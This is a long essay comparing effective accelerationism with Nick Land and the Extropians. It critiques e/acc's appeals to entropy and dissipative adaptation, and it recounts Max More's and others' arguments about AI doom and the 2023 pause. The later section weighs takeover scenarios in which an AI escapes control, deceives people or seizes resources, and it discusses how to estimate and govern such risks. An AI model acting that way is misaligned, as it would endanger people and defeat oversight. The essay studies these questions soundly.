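The evidence that e/acc's founders knew Land's work is in a footnote to the *Notes*. Where the text describes capitalism as intelligence, Verdon and Bayeslord add that Land emphasised the same thing in his "original founding text for accelerationism". They wrote this within two months of the launch, so it was not a later attempt to find respectable ancestors. But they say only that Land "also" emphasised this, which could acknowledge a debt or merely note a coincidence.

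The Notes call the end point of the process the "technocapital singularity", the odd phrase with which Land opened "Meltdown" a quarter of a century earlier. People who had worked out independently that markets process information would have been unlikely to choose the same phrase. Andreessen also uses Land's language and credits him with it.

Neither took over Land's conclusions. Mother Jones traced e/acc to Land but added that its proponents keep their distance from him. His current fame in California is also weak evidence that he influenced e/acc in 2022. Matthew d'Ancona writes that Land found a new audience when a guest on Tucker Carlson's show called him "huge in Silicon Valley", which was long after e/acc had started.

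On most questions that matter to people's lives, e/acc falls somewhere between Land and the Extropians, and its two best-known voices disagree with each other:

| Question | Land | More and the Extropians | E/acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives progress? | Capital, which uses people for as long as it needs them | People who are free to experiment on themselves and their societies | Markets, which are more intelligent than any planner |
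| Can people steer it? | No, and it is too late to try | Yes, if no authority does it for them | Not from the centre, but they can speed it up |
| What becomes of humans? | Machines leave them behind | They become posthuman themselves | Verdon expects intelligence to move into machines; Andreessen expects machines to serve people |
| What is there to look forward to? | Nothing that people would recognise as good | Long life, growing intelligence and expansion into space | Abundance, growing intelligence and expansion into space |

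Land supplied an idea about how the process works and a name for where it leads, but the hope of abundance can't have come from him, because he does not share it.

### More's claim and Noah Smith's remark

On 29 October 2024, More published an essay about e/acc on the blog of Biostasis Technologies, a group concerned with preserving people after death. He summarised it for his own readers on 2 November, in a post that the Lifeboat Foundation reprinted. He wrote that e/acc has "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism as well as in several Singularitarian writers". He criticised e/acc's founders for contrasting it with transhumanism and for telling people to follow the will of the universe. But he found e/acc "more right than wrong", and proposed a version called long/acc that would put longer life first.

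More had written many of the Extropian texts, so he was well placed to notice similarities. He also stood to gain from finding them, because his Institute had closed eighteen years earlier and he could now claim a lively young movement as a descendant.

As support, he cited the economics writer Noah Smith as having noted e/acc's "extropian enthusiasm". But Smith used the phrase in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* to describe Andreessen's manifesto, which he praised as the kind of enthusiasm people needed after "the gloomy 2010s". Smith was describing a mood, and he did not mention e/acc's founders or say where their ideas came from.

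Giulio Prisco, the Italian writer who joined the Extropians in the 1990s, noticed the same mood. He wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that e/acc gave him "similar vibes" to the philosophy that had set his mind on fire thirty years before. Although most of the talk was about AI, he thought e/acc was about everything the Extropian list used to discuss, from nanotechnology to mind uploading. His testimony is evidence that the two movements feel alike to someone who has known both. It doesn't explain how they came to be alike, and Prisco found e/acc after it had formed.

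The Notes share several doctrines with Extropianism. They defend the freedom to experiment, as More did in the Proactionary Principle, and say that people learn about a technology by using it. They express distrust of top-down control by experts. They also call for intelligence to spread beyond the solar system, because most of the available energy is out there. Finally, they favor an archipelago of small states with different rules that compete for members, an idea that would have appealed to the Extropians of the early 1990s.

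None of this is as strong evidence of ancestry as the phrase "technocapital singularity". "Freedom to experiment" is an ordinary phrase, and libertarians who like technology tend to reach these opinions on their own. The mood also had a more immediate cause, which was that Verdon and his friends were unhappy in their jobs at companies the public no longer liked, and wanted to feel proud of their work again.

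### Whom Andreessen called saints

Andreessen's list of patron saints is the best available record of who one leading sympathiser thought had influenced him. It includes Beff Jezos, Bayeslord and Land, and Sobchak mentions Land's inclusion when introducing him in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*. The list omits More, Bell, Drexler, Moravec and Vinge. Since its 56 names include Andy Warhol and the fictional John Galt, the absence of every founder of Extropianism suggests that Andreessen did not think of them as a source.

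Andreessen did include people whom the Extropians admired, among them Kurzweil. The manifesto defines accelerationism as a deliberate effort to fulfil Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil thought the law would more or less fulfil itself, so the urgency is Andreessen's addition. This links the manifesto to transhumanism, but through Kurzweil, whose bestsellers anyone in the industry could have read. The list also includes Kevin Kelly, whose work More recommended, and Louis Rossetto, co-founder of *Wired*, which ran a long article on the Extropians in 1994. Andreessen was starting Netscape that year and may well have seen it.

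Hayek is the hero the two movements most clearly share. The Notes' case against planners is close to his argument that nobody can gather the scattered knowledge on which an economy depends, and More had put him on the Extropian reading list in 1998. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, thought Hayek might seem a surprising choice for Andreessen, because Hayek had fiercely attacked the "religion of the engineers", the nineteenth-century faith that technical experts could redesign society. The Extropians' views contained the same tension, since they wanted to redesign human beings but distrusted anyone who tried to redesign an economy. Two groups of engineers who read Hayek could each have arrived at this combination of views without reading each other's work.

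### Whether the founders had read the Extropians

Membership in the earlier groups does not help much with this question. Verdon was too young for the Extropian list of the 1990s and had no connection to Warwick in the Ccru's time. Several of the others wrote under pseudonyms, so nobody can search the list's archive for their real names.

The strongest clue to an Extropian influence is the name of Verdon's company, Extropic. The word is the adjective from "extropy", and a physicist who chose it presumably knew what it meant and liked it. But he could have picked it up from an encyclopedia article, a friend or a science-fiction novel without reading any of More's work. The company became public only in 2023, so its name is also poor evidence of what he had in mind when e/acc began.

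The passage on transhumanism points the other way. Verdon and Bayeslord distinguish themselves from transhumanists by saying that transhumanists are attached to biology. That is wrong about the Extropians. More's 1990 definition already looked beyond the human form, and the 1996 Principles endorsed uploading. Someone who had read these texts would not have chosen that contrast unless he was careless. The real difference is that More wanted to become posthuman himself and told Yudkowsky in 1999 that he did not wish to be superseded, while Verdon cares less about who gets there. But the Notes do not describe the difference that way, and their version reads like the work of people who knew transhumanism by reputation.

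Ecstatic Integration calls Land's philosophy a "nihilist version" of Californian Extropianism, which suggests a way to connect the two ancestries. If Land had developed his ideas in response to the Extropians, e/acc would descend from them through him, whatever its founders had read. The comparison is apt, since both expected technology to carry intelligence beyond the human and disagreed about whether to welcome this. But Land was writing about capitalism and machines by 1993, drawing on French philosophers and science fiction, and the resemblance doesn't prove that he was responding to the Extropians, because both may have been reacting to the same advances in computing.

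The founders named Land as a source. Extropian ideas, if they reached the founders at all, more likely did so second-hand, through Kurzweil, *Wired* and the general culture of Silicon Valley. A message from before May 2022 in which Verdon or Bayeslord discussed More or *Extropy* would overturn this conclusion. Such a message may exist, since the two spent much of the pandemic talking online.

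## Entropy as a guide to values, from Extropy to effective accelerationism

The Extropians took their name from an opposite of entropy, while the founders of effective accelerationism praise futures that produce entropy faster. Max More used the physics as a metaphor for things he already valued. Verdon and Bayeslord go further, claiming that thermodynamics shows where the universe is heading and that people should help it get there. The physics they cite is real, but it only sets a minimum on how much entropy a hard-to-undo change must produce. It does not imply that intelligence will win, and even if it did, that would not show that people should want this outcome.

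### Entropy, free energy and life

Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements are consistent with a system's overall state. It rises when ink spreads through a glass of water because there are vastly more ways for the ink to be spread out than to sit in one drop. For the same reason, the ink does not form a drop again, and the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall.

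Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. A warm lake holds a lot of energy, but nobody can run an engine on it if everything nearby is equally warm. Food, petrol and sunlight are useful because their energy has not yet spread evenly into their surroundings.

A living thing can build and repair itself because it takes in free energy and gives off heat and waste, which raise the entropy of its surroundings by more than the organism lowers its own. A refrigerator similarly makes ice by warming the kitchen. The Earth receives light from the Sun's surface, at about 6,000 kelvin, and sends the energy back into space at about 288. Heat carries entropy roughly equal to its energy divided by its temperature, so each unit of energy takes away about 20 times as much entropy as it brought. This is easily enough to offset the local decreases in entropy involved in growing forests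 and building cities. But a planet of bare rock exports entropy too, so the flow that makes life possible doesn't guarantee that it will arise.

### Extropy as a metaphor

In his 1998 definition, More counted order as only one part of extropy, alongside qualities such as intelligence and vitality. Outsiders tended to take the word more literally. The Observer wrote in 1995 that the Extropians were "devoted to fighting entropy" and the eventual heat death of the universe, which would be hopeless if it meant lowering the universe's total entropy.

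An earlier version of the definition encouraged this reading by calling extropy "a measure" of eight things, including energy, experience, diversity and growth. On 26 July 1996 Lyle Burkhead, a member of the mailing list, asked, "Measure? in what units?" He also asked why anyone should want more experience regardless of its kind. He thought that philosophers should find out what the world is like before deciding what to do, and that More had started from the conclusion.

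More replied the next day that extropy was not exactly the opposite of entropy, either in thermodynamics or in information theory, and that nobody could measure it scientifically as a whole. He had already dropped "experience" from the definition as too vague, and he now offered to replace "measure" with "extent". That December, More (1996) warned the list against "pseudo-precision" in *The current definition of "extropy"* and pointed out that scientists already had a technical term, negentropy. In March 1999 he drafted a definition that called extropy a metaphor "loosely related" to negentropy. Yudkowsky, then nineteen, thought even this linked the two too closely and suggested telling readers not to confuse them.

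The Extropians were right to separate extropy from low entropy. A perfect crystal near absolute zero has almost no entropy, but it has no intelligence or vitality either. By 2003 Max More was writing of "functional order", which a crystal lacks. The entropy metaphor gave the Extropians a name and a mood, but it didn't explain why anyone should value intelligence or long life. Readers had to look for that explanation elsewhere in Extropian writings.

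### The Crooks theorem

Verdon and Bayeslord begin where Burkhead wanted philosophers to begin, with the nature of the world. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they appeal to a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It concerns a small system that exchanges heat with surroundings at a steady temperature, such as a molecule in water. Take any sequence of movements the system might go through, and compare it with the same sequence run backwards, like a film in reverse. Crooks showed that

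probability of forward sequence ÷ probability of reverse sequence = e^(Q/kT)

where Q is the heat released on the way forward, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The quantity kT is roughly the energy of random jostling at that temperature. If a sequence releases ten times that much heat, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse. If an outside force is pushing on the system, the force must run backwards in the reverse case too.

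The theorem only compares a process with its own reverse, but Verdon and Bayeslord need it to rank different processes against each other. Suppose one simple reaction has a 1% chance of happening in the next minute and a one-in-a-million chance of running backwards, while another has a 50% chance of happening and a 25% chance of running backwards. By Crooks's formula, the first releases 9.2 kT of heat and the second only 0.7 kT, yet the second is fifty times as likely to happen.

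### England's minimum price for a copy

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied this reasoning to things that copy themselves. Jeremy England, a physicist at MIT, started with one copy of a replicator and its raw materials and asked how likely it was to become two, and how likely the new copy was to turn back into raw materials. Over a short time, the first chance is proportional to the growth rate g and the second to the decay rate δ. The more lopsided the two are, the more entropy the copying must produce:

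Q/T + ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here Q/T is the heat released divided by the temperature, ΔS is the change in the system's internal entropy, both in units of Boltzmann's constant, and ln is the natural logarithm. The minimum entropy produced per copy is therefore higher for a replicator that copies itself quickly and lasts a long time than for one that copies itself slowly or breaks down quickly.

England (2012) worked through an example in the preprint of the paper. Biochemists had made an RNA molecule that could double its numbers in an hour. RNA in water has a half-life of about four years, and England assumed that the internal entropy barely changed. DNA lasts far longer, so he asked what would happen if the same reaction used DNA instead:

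| | RNA | DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to double | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Time to fall apart | 4 years | 30 million years |
| Second time divided by the first | About 35,000 | About 260 billion |
| Natural logarithm of that ratio | 10.5 | 26.3 |
| Minimum heat at 25 °C, in kilocalories per mole | 6.2 | 15.6 |
| Heat the reaction releases | About 10 | About 10 |

England's published figures for the minimum heat are 7 for RNA and 16 for DNA, presumably because he assumed a slightly warmer solution. By these figures, the RNA molecule gives off close to the minimum heat. With the same fuel, the DNA version would need more than a year to double, instead of an hour. England found this interesting because many biologists already suspected, for other reasons, that life began with RNA.

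He also estimated that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum heat. If that were right, physics would explain a good deal about how efficient bacteria are.

### Whether the bound applies to real replicators

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepted England's general method but found that it does not limit real replicators in this way. In the derivation, decay means that the copy turns back into exactly the materials it came from. The four-year figure in the RNA example is for a different reaction, in which water breaks the strand and leaves a different waste product. The true reverse of copying consumes a by-product called pyrophosphate, and can take as little as a minute for each unit of the strand when pyrophosphate is plentiful. Since the two kinds of decay are separate reactions, the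 speed of one does not determine how much energy the other dissipates.

The difference is enormous for bacteria. England based his minimum on the chance that every peptide bond in a cell would break during one 20-minute division. That chance is so small that the minimum is huge. Real bacteria die far more often, at a rate of about five in 10,000 per generation. Using that rate, Kolchinsky calculated a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy, less than a cell produces by splitting a single molecule of its fuel, ATP. A division produces about 330 billion units, so the bound, though correct, is nearly useless.

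Kolchinsky also argued that no replicator could fit the formula exactly. If single copies readily fell back into their ingredients, the ingredients would also readily form copies on their own, so replication would be unnecessary. The reverse of copying normally requires two copies to meet, so it does not happen at the fixed rate per copy that England's population model assumes.

The more general result still holds. A change that is much more likely than its exact reverse must produce entropy, whether or not anything copies itself. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives England's relation by treating the particles' motion as deterministic. Some people doubt that it needed a new name, and *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) reports the view that physicists could handle living systems with the older method of tracking the entropy produced inside them and carried across their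 boundaries.

### Why the most wasteful future need not be the likeliest

Verdon and Bayeslord rely on another of England's ideas, dissipative adaptation, to argue that whatever dissipates the most energy will prevail. This does not follow from the minimum dissipation that copying requires. They take dissipative adaptation to show that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. From this they derive life, evolution, intelligence and eventually capitalism.

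Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, studied which of two outcomes is likelier when an outside force keeps pushing on a system. An outcome is likelier if many microscopic arrangements count as that outcome and if the barriers to reaching it are low. When these factors are equal, an outcome is likelier if reaching it reliably releases a lot of heat. Heat that varies widely from one path to another counts for less.

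They illustrated this with a particle that sits between two identical hollows. An outside force regularly lowers the barrier on the left, and the particle releases heat when it jumps across. If the barrier is normally ten times the thermal energy kT, then at the best moment the particle is about 148 times as likely to jump left as right. Here the more likely jump is also the one that releases more heat. But Perunov and his co-authors had set up the model so that the particle could return equally easily from either side. If the left barrier were 10 kT higher throughout, jumps across it would be 22,000 times rarer in both directions but would release just as much heat. The particle would then be about 148 times less likely to jump left than right.

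Perunov and colleagues wrote that a system is not expected to follow the path with the highest average dissipation. England repeated the caution in 2015, in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on a later critique. He wrote that a system that absorbed a lot of energy in the past may not continue to do so, and that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". For example, a wine glass absorbs energy very well while it resonates with a loud note, but stops doing so once it shatters.

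Some experiments fit dissipative adaptation. When researchers put metal beads in oil under a strong voltage, the beads form branching shapes that carry more current and give off more heat. But theorists have since found cases where dissipation does not explain the outcome. Mandal, Sen and Astumian (2022), in *Kinetic asymmetry versus dissipation in the evolution of chemical systems*, modelled an enzyme in a channel with its raw material at one end and its product at the other. The enzyme drifts only if it moves at different speeds when empty and when loaded, and also releases the two substances unequally. Without both differences, it stays evenly spread however much energy it uses. Nor does it end up where it would dissipate the most energy. In a model of self-assembly, *Stochastic paths controlling speed and dissipation* (2021) found that faster assembly need not dissipate more energy.

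These are models of small chemical systems, so dissipative adaptation may still occur elsewhere. But they show that it is not a universal law, and Verdon and Bayeslord apply it to everything.

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer dr_s (2023), in *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, found no serious mistake in England's mathematics but objected to this use of it. England's argument needs an outside source of useful energy. The Earth has the Sun, but the universe has no known outside source. Even for planets, the principle predicts very little. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives roughly as much sunlight in total, and it turns all of it into heat without any life. To find out whether a planet would develop life, a scientist would still have to work out the chemistry.

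If the universe favoured whatever produces the most entropy, it would favour black holes far more than civilisations. In dr_s's example, a civilisation that uses all the energy of the Milky Way stops two small black holes from merging near an inhabited system, and so prevents more entropy than it would produce in trillions of years.

Dissipation also does not favour intelligence in particular. In an afternoon, a forest fire releases energy that the trees took decades to store. Intelligence may help a species find more fuel, as Verdon and Bayeslord expect, but this is a claim about ecology and economics and would need evidence from those fields. It also gives no reason to think the winning intelligence would be human or care about humans.

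### Fisher's theorem

The *Notes* also rely on Ronald Fisher's theorem that selection improves a population faster when its members differ more in fitness. Verdon and Bayeslord state the theorem nearly correctly but leave out conditions that matter when they apply it to an economy.

Fisher's result applies only to inherited differences. In the example of ten companies, half of them growing and half standing still, total growth speeds up only if the same five keep growing. If a different five grow each year by chance, the total keeps growing at about 5% a year. Companies do pass on good methods, but nobody knows how much of their success comes from those methods rather than luck.

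Fisher's theorem also describes how quickly fitness improves, not how high it is. Ten companies that all grow by 10% have no variance, yet they do better than the mixed group as long as conditions stay the same. A government could easily add variance by making some companies worse. Finally, the theorem covers only the effect of selection. It leaves out changes in the surroundings, which can lower everyone's fitness at the same time, so a population can go extinct even while the theorem holds.

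Their practical advice is better than this argument for it. When nobody knows which method will work, it makes sense to let people try several. That is an old argument for open markets, and it does not depend on a theorem from genetics. It does not support "variance in all variables", since few people would want laboratories to vary more in how carefully they handle smallpox.

### The "will of the universe"

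Even if the physics had been right and the universe did tend towards larger and smarter civilisations, this would not support Verdon and Bayeslord's conclusion that people should follow "the will of the universe". The fact that something tends to happen does not by itself make it good. For most of history nature killed a large share of children, as dr_s points out, and people were right to resist. A reader of the *Notes* gave the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body should feed new plants.

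The wording of the *Notes* hides the gap between the physics and the goal. In the passage on physics, matter turns free energy into entropy. In the passage on e/acc's aims, civilisations turn it into "utility". Physicists can measure entropy, but no instrument measures utility, which depends on what someone wants. The word "utility" makes the goal sound attractive, but even on a generous reading, the thermodynamics supports only the claim about entropy.

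Verdon and Bayeslord also make a more practical argument, which does not depend on the universe having a will. They think that people who try to control development from the top will lose in the long run, because a society that keeps adapting will outperform one that stands still. If so, a society that resists development will fall behind without stopping it.

This is a serious argument against acting alone, since a country that gives up a powerful technology may well fall behind one that does not. But it depends on a rival carrying on, so it is as much a reason to seek an agreement with that rival as to compete. People have also overcome selection before. Smallpox was very good at copying itself, but a worldwide vaccination campaign had wiped it out by 1980. A society can also slow one technology without stagnating in everything else.

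The argument also weakens the case for having a movement. If the outcome is certain, supporters can only make it happen sooner, and anyone who expects to dislike it has a reason to delay it. If their efforts can change the outcome, it was not certain, and they still have to explain why the outcome they want is better than the alternatives. Verdon could say that growth brings cures, wealth and knowledge, and many Extropians would have agreed, but those reasons come from what people value and do not depend on Crooks's work.

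### Local order and faster entropy production

The Extropians wanted more order in minds and societies, and e/acc's founders celebrate the entropy that creating such order produces. To some extent the two go together, because building a brain or a city always releases heat. More expected his goals to need more and more energy, telling Burkhead, "Try going to the stars on a small energy budget."

More's standard and the standard of entropy production conflict when someone finds a way to do the same thing with less energy. An LED lamp gives as much light as an old filament bulb with a fraction of the electricity. This is pure gain by More's standard, because the saved energy can do something else, but a loss by the standard of entropy production unless people use the savings to burn at least as much energy as before. They sometimes do, but because they want the extra light or computing, not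 the entropy.

Intelligence may itself reduce waste. Ueltzhöffer (2020), in *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation*, starts from the result that the heat a system wastes while extracting work sets an upper limit on how much useless information it holds about its surroundings. A system under pressure to be efficient therefore has to keep mainly information that helps it predict. Ueltzhöffer set out to study how this pressure fits with the opposing tendency of some structures to dissipate as much as they can.

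They also treat time differently. Suppose a civilisation has a fixed stock of fuel that would last a thousand years at one rate of use and a hundred years at ten times that rate. It produces about the same total entropy either way, so burning the fuel faster only ends the civilisation sooner. Max More wanted people to live without a fixed limit, so he had reason to make the fuel last. Verdon and Bayeslord could answer that a fast-growing civilisation would reach new stars before its fuel ran out. That might be true, but the case for speed would then depend on the odds of finding more fuel, which someone would have to estimate.

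### Extropic

Verdon's company carries the Extropians' word, but it works on a narrower problem, which is the electricity that AI uses.

Many AI methods need large quantities of random numbers that follow a particular pattern. An ordinary chip suppresses the random jitter in its circuits and then spends energy calculating numbers that look random. Extropic instead uses the jitter as its source of randomness. Its circuits flip unpredictably between two states, and its engineers adjust the voltages so that the flips follow the pattern the program needs. The company's first prototypes used superconductors, which need extreme cold, but it later switched to ordinary transistors that work at room temperature.

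In October 2025 Extropic published a design for a computer made of such circuits. The company estimated that the machine could match a graphics processor at generating tiny greyscale pictures of clothes while using about 10,000 times less energy. It had built and tested small prototype chips by then, but it based the estimate on modelling a larger machine that did not yet exist. By the end of 2025 it had not shown that the approach would work for the large language models that use most of AI's electricity.

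The physics behind these chips is much firmer than the physics behind the *Notes*, because engineers can measure how random circuits behave and how much power they draw. If the estimate is right, Extropic can get the same result while producing far less entropy, which is closer to what More meant by "extropy" than to Verdon's philosophy. Verdon would no doubt expect people to use the saved energy to run more AI.

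## Extropian veterans against AI doom and the pause, 2023 to 2026

The Extropian veterans who argued against predictions of AI doom relied on economics, probability and a distrust of regulators, whereas the founders of effective accelerationism appealed to physics. Max More, the most persistent of these veterans, answered Yudkowsky in essays from 2023 onwards and argued with him online in January 2026. Not all the other veterans of the mailing list agreed with More, and Bostrom, who had done most to publicise the danger of superintelligence, came to worry that people might never build it.

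### The pause letter and the *Time* article

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called for a six-month pause, during which laboratories would write safety protocols for outside experts to audit. If the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause, it called for governments to impose a moratorium. Thousands of people signed, and Skeptic lists Elon Musk, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among them.

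Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In an article TIME published on 29 March, he wrote that its moratorium would be better than none but that the letter was "asking for too little". He was worried about AI smarter than people, and thought a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing, because nobody can calculate in advance what will happen when. He wanted governments to shut down large training runs everywhere, with no end date, and to enforce the ban by air strike if necessary. The next day, he told an interviewer that he had thought governments very unlikely to agree until friends told him that people outside the technology industry were more receptive. Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, reports that Yudkowsky puts the chance of annihilation above 95%.

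Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind objected to the pause for a different reason. In a book passage quoted in *williamkiely's shortform*, he said there was some hope while the few leading developers all knew one another, but that after a moratorium "you'd be beholden to random actors". In May 2023, after Hassabis and other AI leaders signed a statement about the risk of extinction, someone on the extropy-chat list similarly replied in *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that aligning the leading companies' systems would not stop terrorists from using their own.

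### More's first answer

Max More responded within days in "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress". In *AI Apocalypse*, the Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2023) quotes More as calling the moratorium "a terrible idea" and tougher measures even worse. Cannon agreed with Yudkowsky about the size of the risk but with More about the pause.

More observed that people have predicted global disasters for centuries and have been wrong every time. That record is a reason to ask for strong evidence, but as Vinge had noted, only survivors can look back on it. More also expected China and Russia to ignore a pause or exploit it, and he wanted AI companies to keep some of their research confidential so that hostile developers could not catch up. Goertzel disagrees with him about secrecy and wants the research in the open.

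More's next worry was a "hardware overhang", in which chips keep improving during a pause and laboratories can suddenly train much larger systems when it ends. A longer pause would allow a larger jump. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows by about 19% in six months but 32-fold in ten years. The objection is therefore weak against the letter and much stronger against Yudkowsky's indefinite ban, unless the ban also restricts chip production.

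More also doubted that a superintelligence would want to harm people, because it could gain more by trading with them. He appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. For example, an AI might be able to write 1,000 programs or make 100 chairs in an hour, while a person can write one program or make one chair. The AI gives up ten programs to make a chair and the person gives up only one, so both gain if the AI trades five programs for each chair.

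The arithmetic shows that trading is better than making everything oneself, but not that it is better than taking the person's wood and workshop, which is what people who fear AI expect a much stronger party to do. More also argued that there would probably be many AIs with conflicting goals, so no single one would dominate. But AIs that keep one another in check could still harm people, as rival armies harm those whose land they fight over.

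### Multiplying and adding risks

In June 2023 More published a longer essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", asking people to consider what they would lose without advanced AI. It listed eight conditions from the essayist Rohit Krishnan that supposedly must all hold before AI causes a catastrophe. The AI must have real intelligence, pursue its own aims, be able to act in the world, escape control, be the only one of its kind, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. Giving each condition a moderate probability and multiplying the eight together produces a very small number.

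In *The rise of AI* (2023), the British futurist David Wood objected that AI can go wrong in many ways. Someone might configure it badly or hack it. It might have a design flaw, meet a situation its makers had not foreseen, or interact badly with other AIs. Wood concluded that people should add the probabilities of these failures, so each one raises the total.

More replied in the comments three days later. He said this point had made him think the most, and that he had been "uneasy about the multiplicative approach" while writing. He had ended up presenting his own list of factors as obstacles to disaster, without multiplying them. He still thought multiplying mostly suited the specific AI doom scenario, but agreed that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks.

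The choice of method makes an enormous difference:

| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Eight independent conditions, each 50% likely | 0.4% |
| Eight independent conditions, each 90% likely | 43% |
| Eight conditions, each 50% likely, that tend to hold together | 33% |
| Four independent routes to disaster, each 2% likely | About 8% |

The third row assumes that one unknown fact, such as whether present methods can produce machines that plan well, affects all eight conditions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they can, and that each condition has a 95% chance of holding if they can and a 5% chance if they can't. Each condition is still 50% likely overall, but the chance that all eight hold is 85 times as high as in the first row. A connection like this is very plausible, since a more intelligent machine would also be better at deceiving people, acting in the world and escaping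 control.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance of one particular story in which every step is necessary. Yudkowsky's claims are about how likely AI is to kill everyone by any route, which calls for adding the probabilities of different routes. Several of Krishnan's conditions are unnecessary for that outcome. Ten AIs could do the damage as well as one, people could improve an AI that did not improve itself, and a machine too powerful to stop would not need to deceive anyone. Removing those three conditions raises the figure in the first row from 0.4% to 3%.

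Wood's method has limits too. A long list of possible failures may still add up to a small risk if each one is very unlikely. If the failures tend to happen together, for instance because the same careless company causes all of them, the chance of at least one happening is less than the sum of their separate chances. Wood thought that only a combination of two or more adverse developments would destroy humanity, so he also has to multiply the probabilities within each combination before adding the results.

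Multiplying the probabilities does give a reason to doubt extreme confidence. To get a 95% chance of doom from eight independent conditions, Yudkowsky would have to be 99.4% sure of each. He can avoid this by arguing that many routes lead to doom, but then he has to rule out nearly all the alternatives.

Even the smallest number in the table is too large to ignore. Price (2023) points out in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely disregard it. Few people would board an aircraft with a 0.4% (about one in 256) chance of crashing.

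### Liability instead of a Department of AI

Wood also accused More of offering only two choices, stopping AI or rushing ahead, which More denied. He wanted to hold the makers and users of AI responsible through insurance and existing law, including product recalls. He pointed out that someone who wanted speed above all else would have exempted AI companies from liability. His measures would slow development compared with doing nothing. The pause letter's signatories had asked for liability too.

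More mainly opposed a central Department of AI. He thought such agencies nearly always block innovations until someone proves them safe, and gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a classic example. He recommended the economist Gordon Tullock's work on why officials serve their own interests and those of the industries they regulate. Wood answered that regulators could allow mistakes that cause local harm, so that people learn from them, and apply stricter rules where a mistake could ruin the whole world. Those stricter rules are roughly the exception that More's Proactionary Principle lacks.

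Joy had already objected in 2000 that no developer could pay for the worst disasters. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, lawsuits could recover at most a tenth of that from the company, plus whatever insurers could afford to pay. A company also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Robin Hanson has tried to adapt liability to this problem. He is less worried than many people about sudden doom, but in *Foom Liability*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he looked for a policy that would do a lot of good if the risk is high and little harm if it is low. "Foom" is his and Yudkowsky's word for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities. Hanson thinks it would require an AI that people had told to improve itself, and that found an unusually large improvement. The discovery would have to stay secret, help with a very wide range of tasks and keep producing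 rapid gains.

He proposes charging owners more for an accident the more it resembles such a scenario. If damages doubled for each warning sign, for example, the owner would pay eight times the usual amount for an accident with three of them. Owners would then have a reason to prevent small disasters that look like the beginning of a large one, while courts could still punish them.

This depends on small disasters coming first. Hanson has reason to expect them, because he argued in 2008 that tools which improve one another usually run out of quick gains, and that at most three bursts of such improvement in history had substantially changed the world economy's growth. Yudkowsky thinks the first serious failure could be the last, in which case nobody would pay the higher damages.

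### More's brakes on the singularity

In June 2025 More began a series of essays in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity". The essay returned to the "surge" he had predicted in 1998 and to his reasons for expecting change to come in stages. One of his examples of a brake was customer-management software, which works only if salespeople trust one another enough to share leads. He also pointed out that countries regulate AI differently and that many people distrust it. He still doubted that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI.

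Productivity figures partly support him. In the United States, productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020, although computers became widespread in the second period. However, many people who expect a singularity expect a sudden break in the trend, which past figures cannot rule out.

The brakes More describes apply much better to the economy than to AI laboratories. A hospital may take years to change how its doctors work, but a laboratory can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training. It could in principle build something dangerous while most companies were still working out how to use the previous model. This is why Amodei's 2026 plan includes a waiting period.

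More's modest expectations for language models also weaken his case against a pause. In Prisco's *A conversation with Max More*, he doubts that they will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the near future. If he is right, a short delay would lead to fewer deaths than he suggests elsewhere. In February 2026, Wood proposed that donors fund experiments to rejuvenate middle-aged mice, arguing that progress against ageing would reduce the pressure to rush AI. He runs the foundation behind those experiments, so he has an interest in this conclusion.

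Later in 2025, More argued against comparing AI with two earlier cases. Before the first nuclear test, physicists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and in the 1980s governments agreed to phase out the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer. Reletter's listing for *Extropic Thoughts* quotes the opening of his essay "From Trinity to the Singularity", in which More argued that both cases involved small, controllable systems and measurable risks, whereas AI is global, diffuse and uncertain.

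He has a good point about CFCs, since a handful of companies made them and could sell substitutes. But the nuclear comparison works against him, because the physicists went ahead only after their calculations showed that the atmosphere would not burn. Nobody can do such a calculation for superintelligence, as More and Yudkowsky agree, and the physicists would hardly have treated the lack of one as permission to proceed.

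### The debate of 9 January 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Natasha Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and Yudkowsky met online at a Humanity+ event without a moderator. Peter Voss introduced them by saying that consciousness was the most important issue in AI, though no scientific test for it exists. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), the fullest account of the event, reports that Voss thinks language models are already conscious because more than a million people use them as therapists. Such use is better evidence that people like talking to the models than that the models feel anything.

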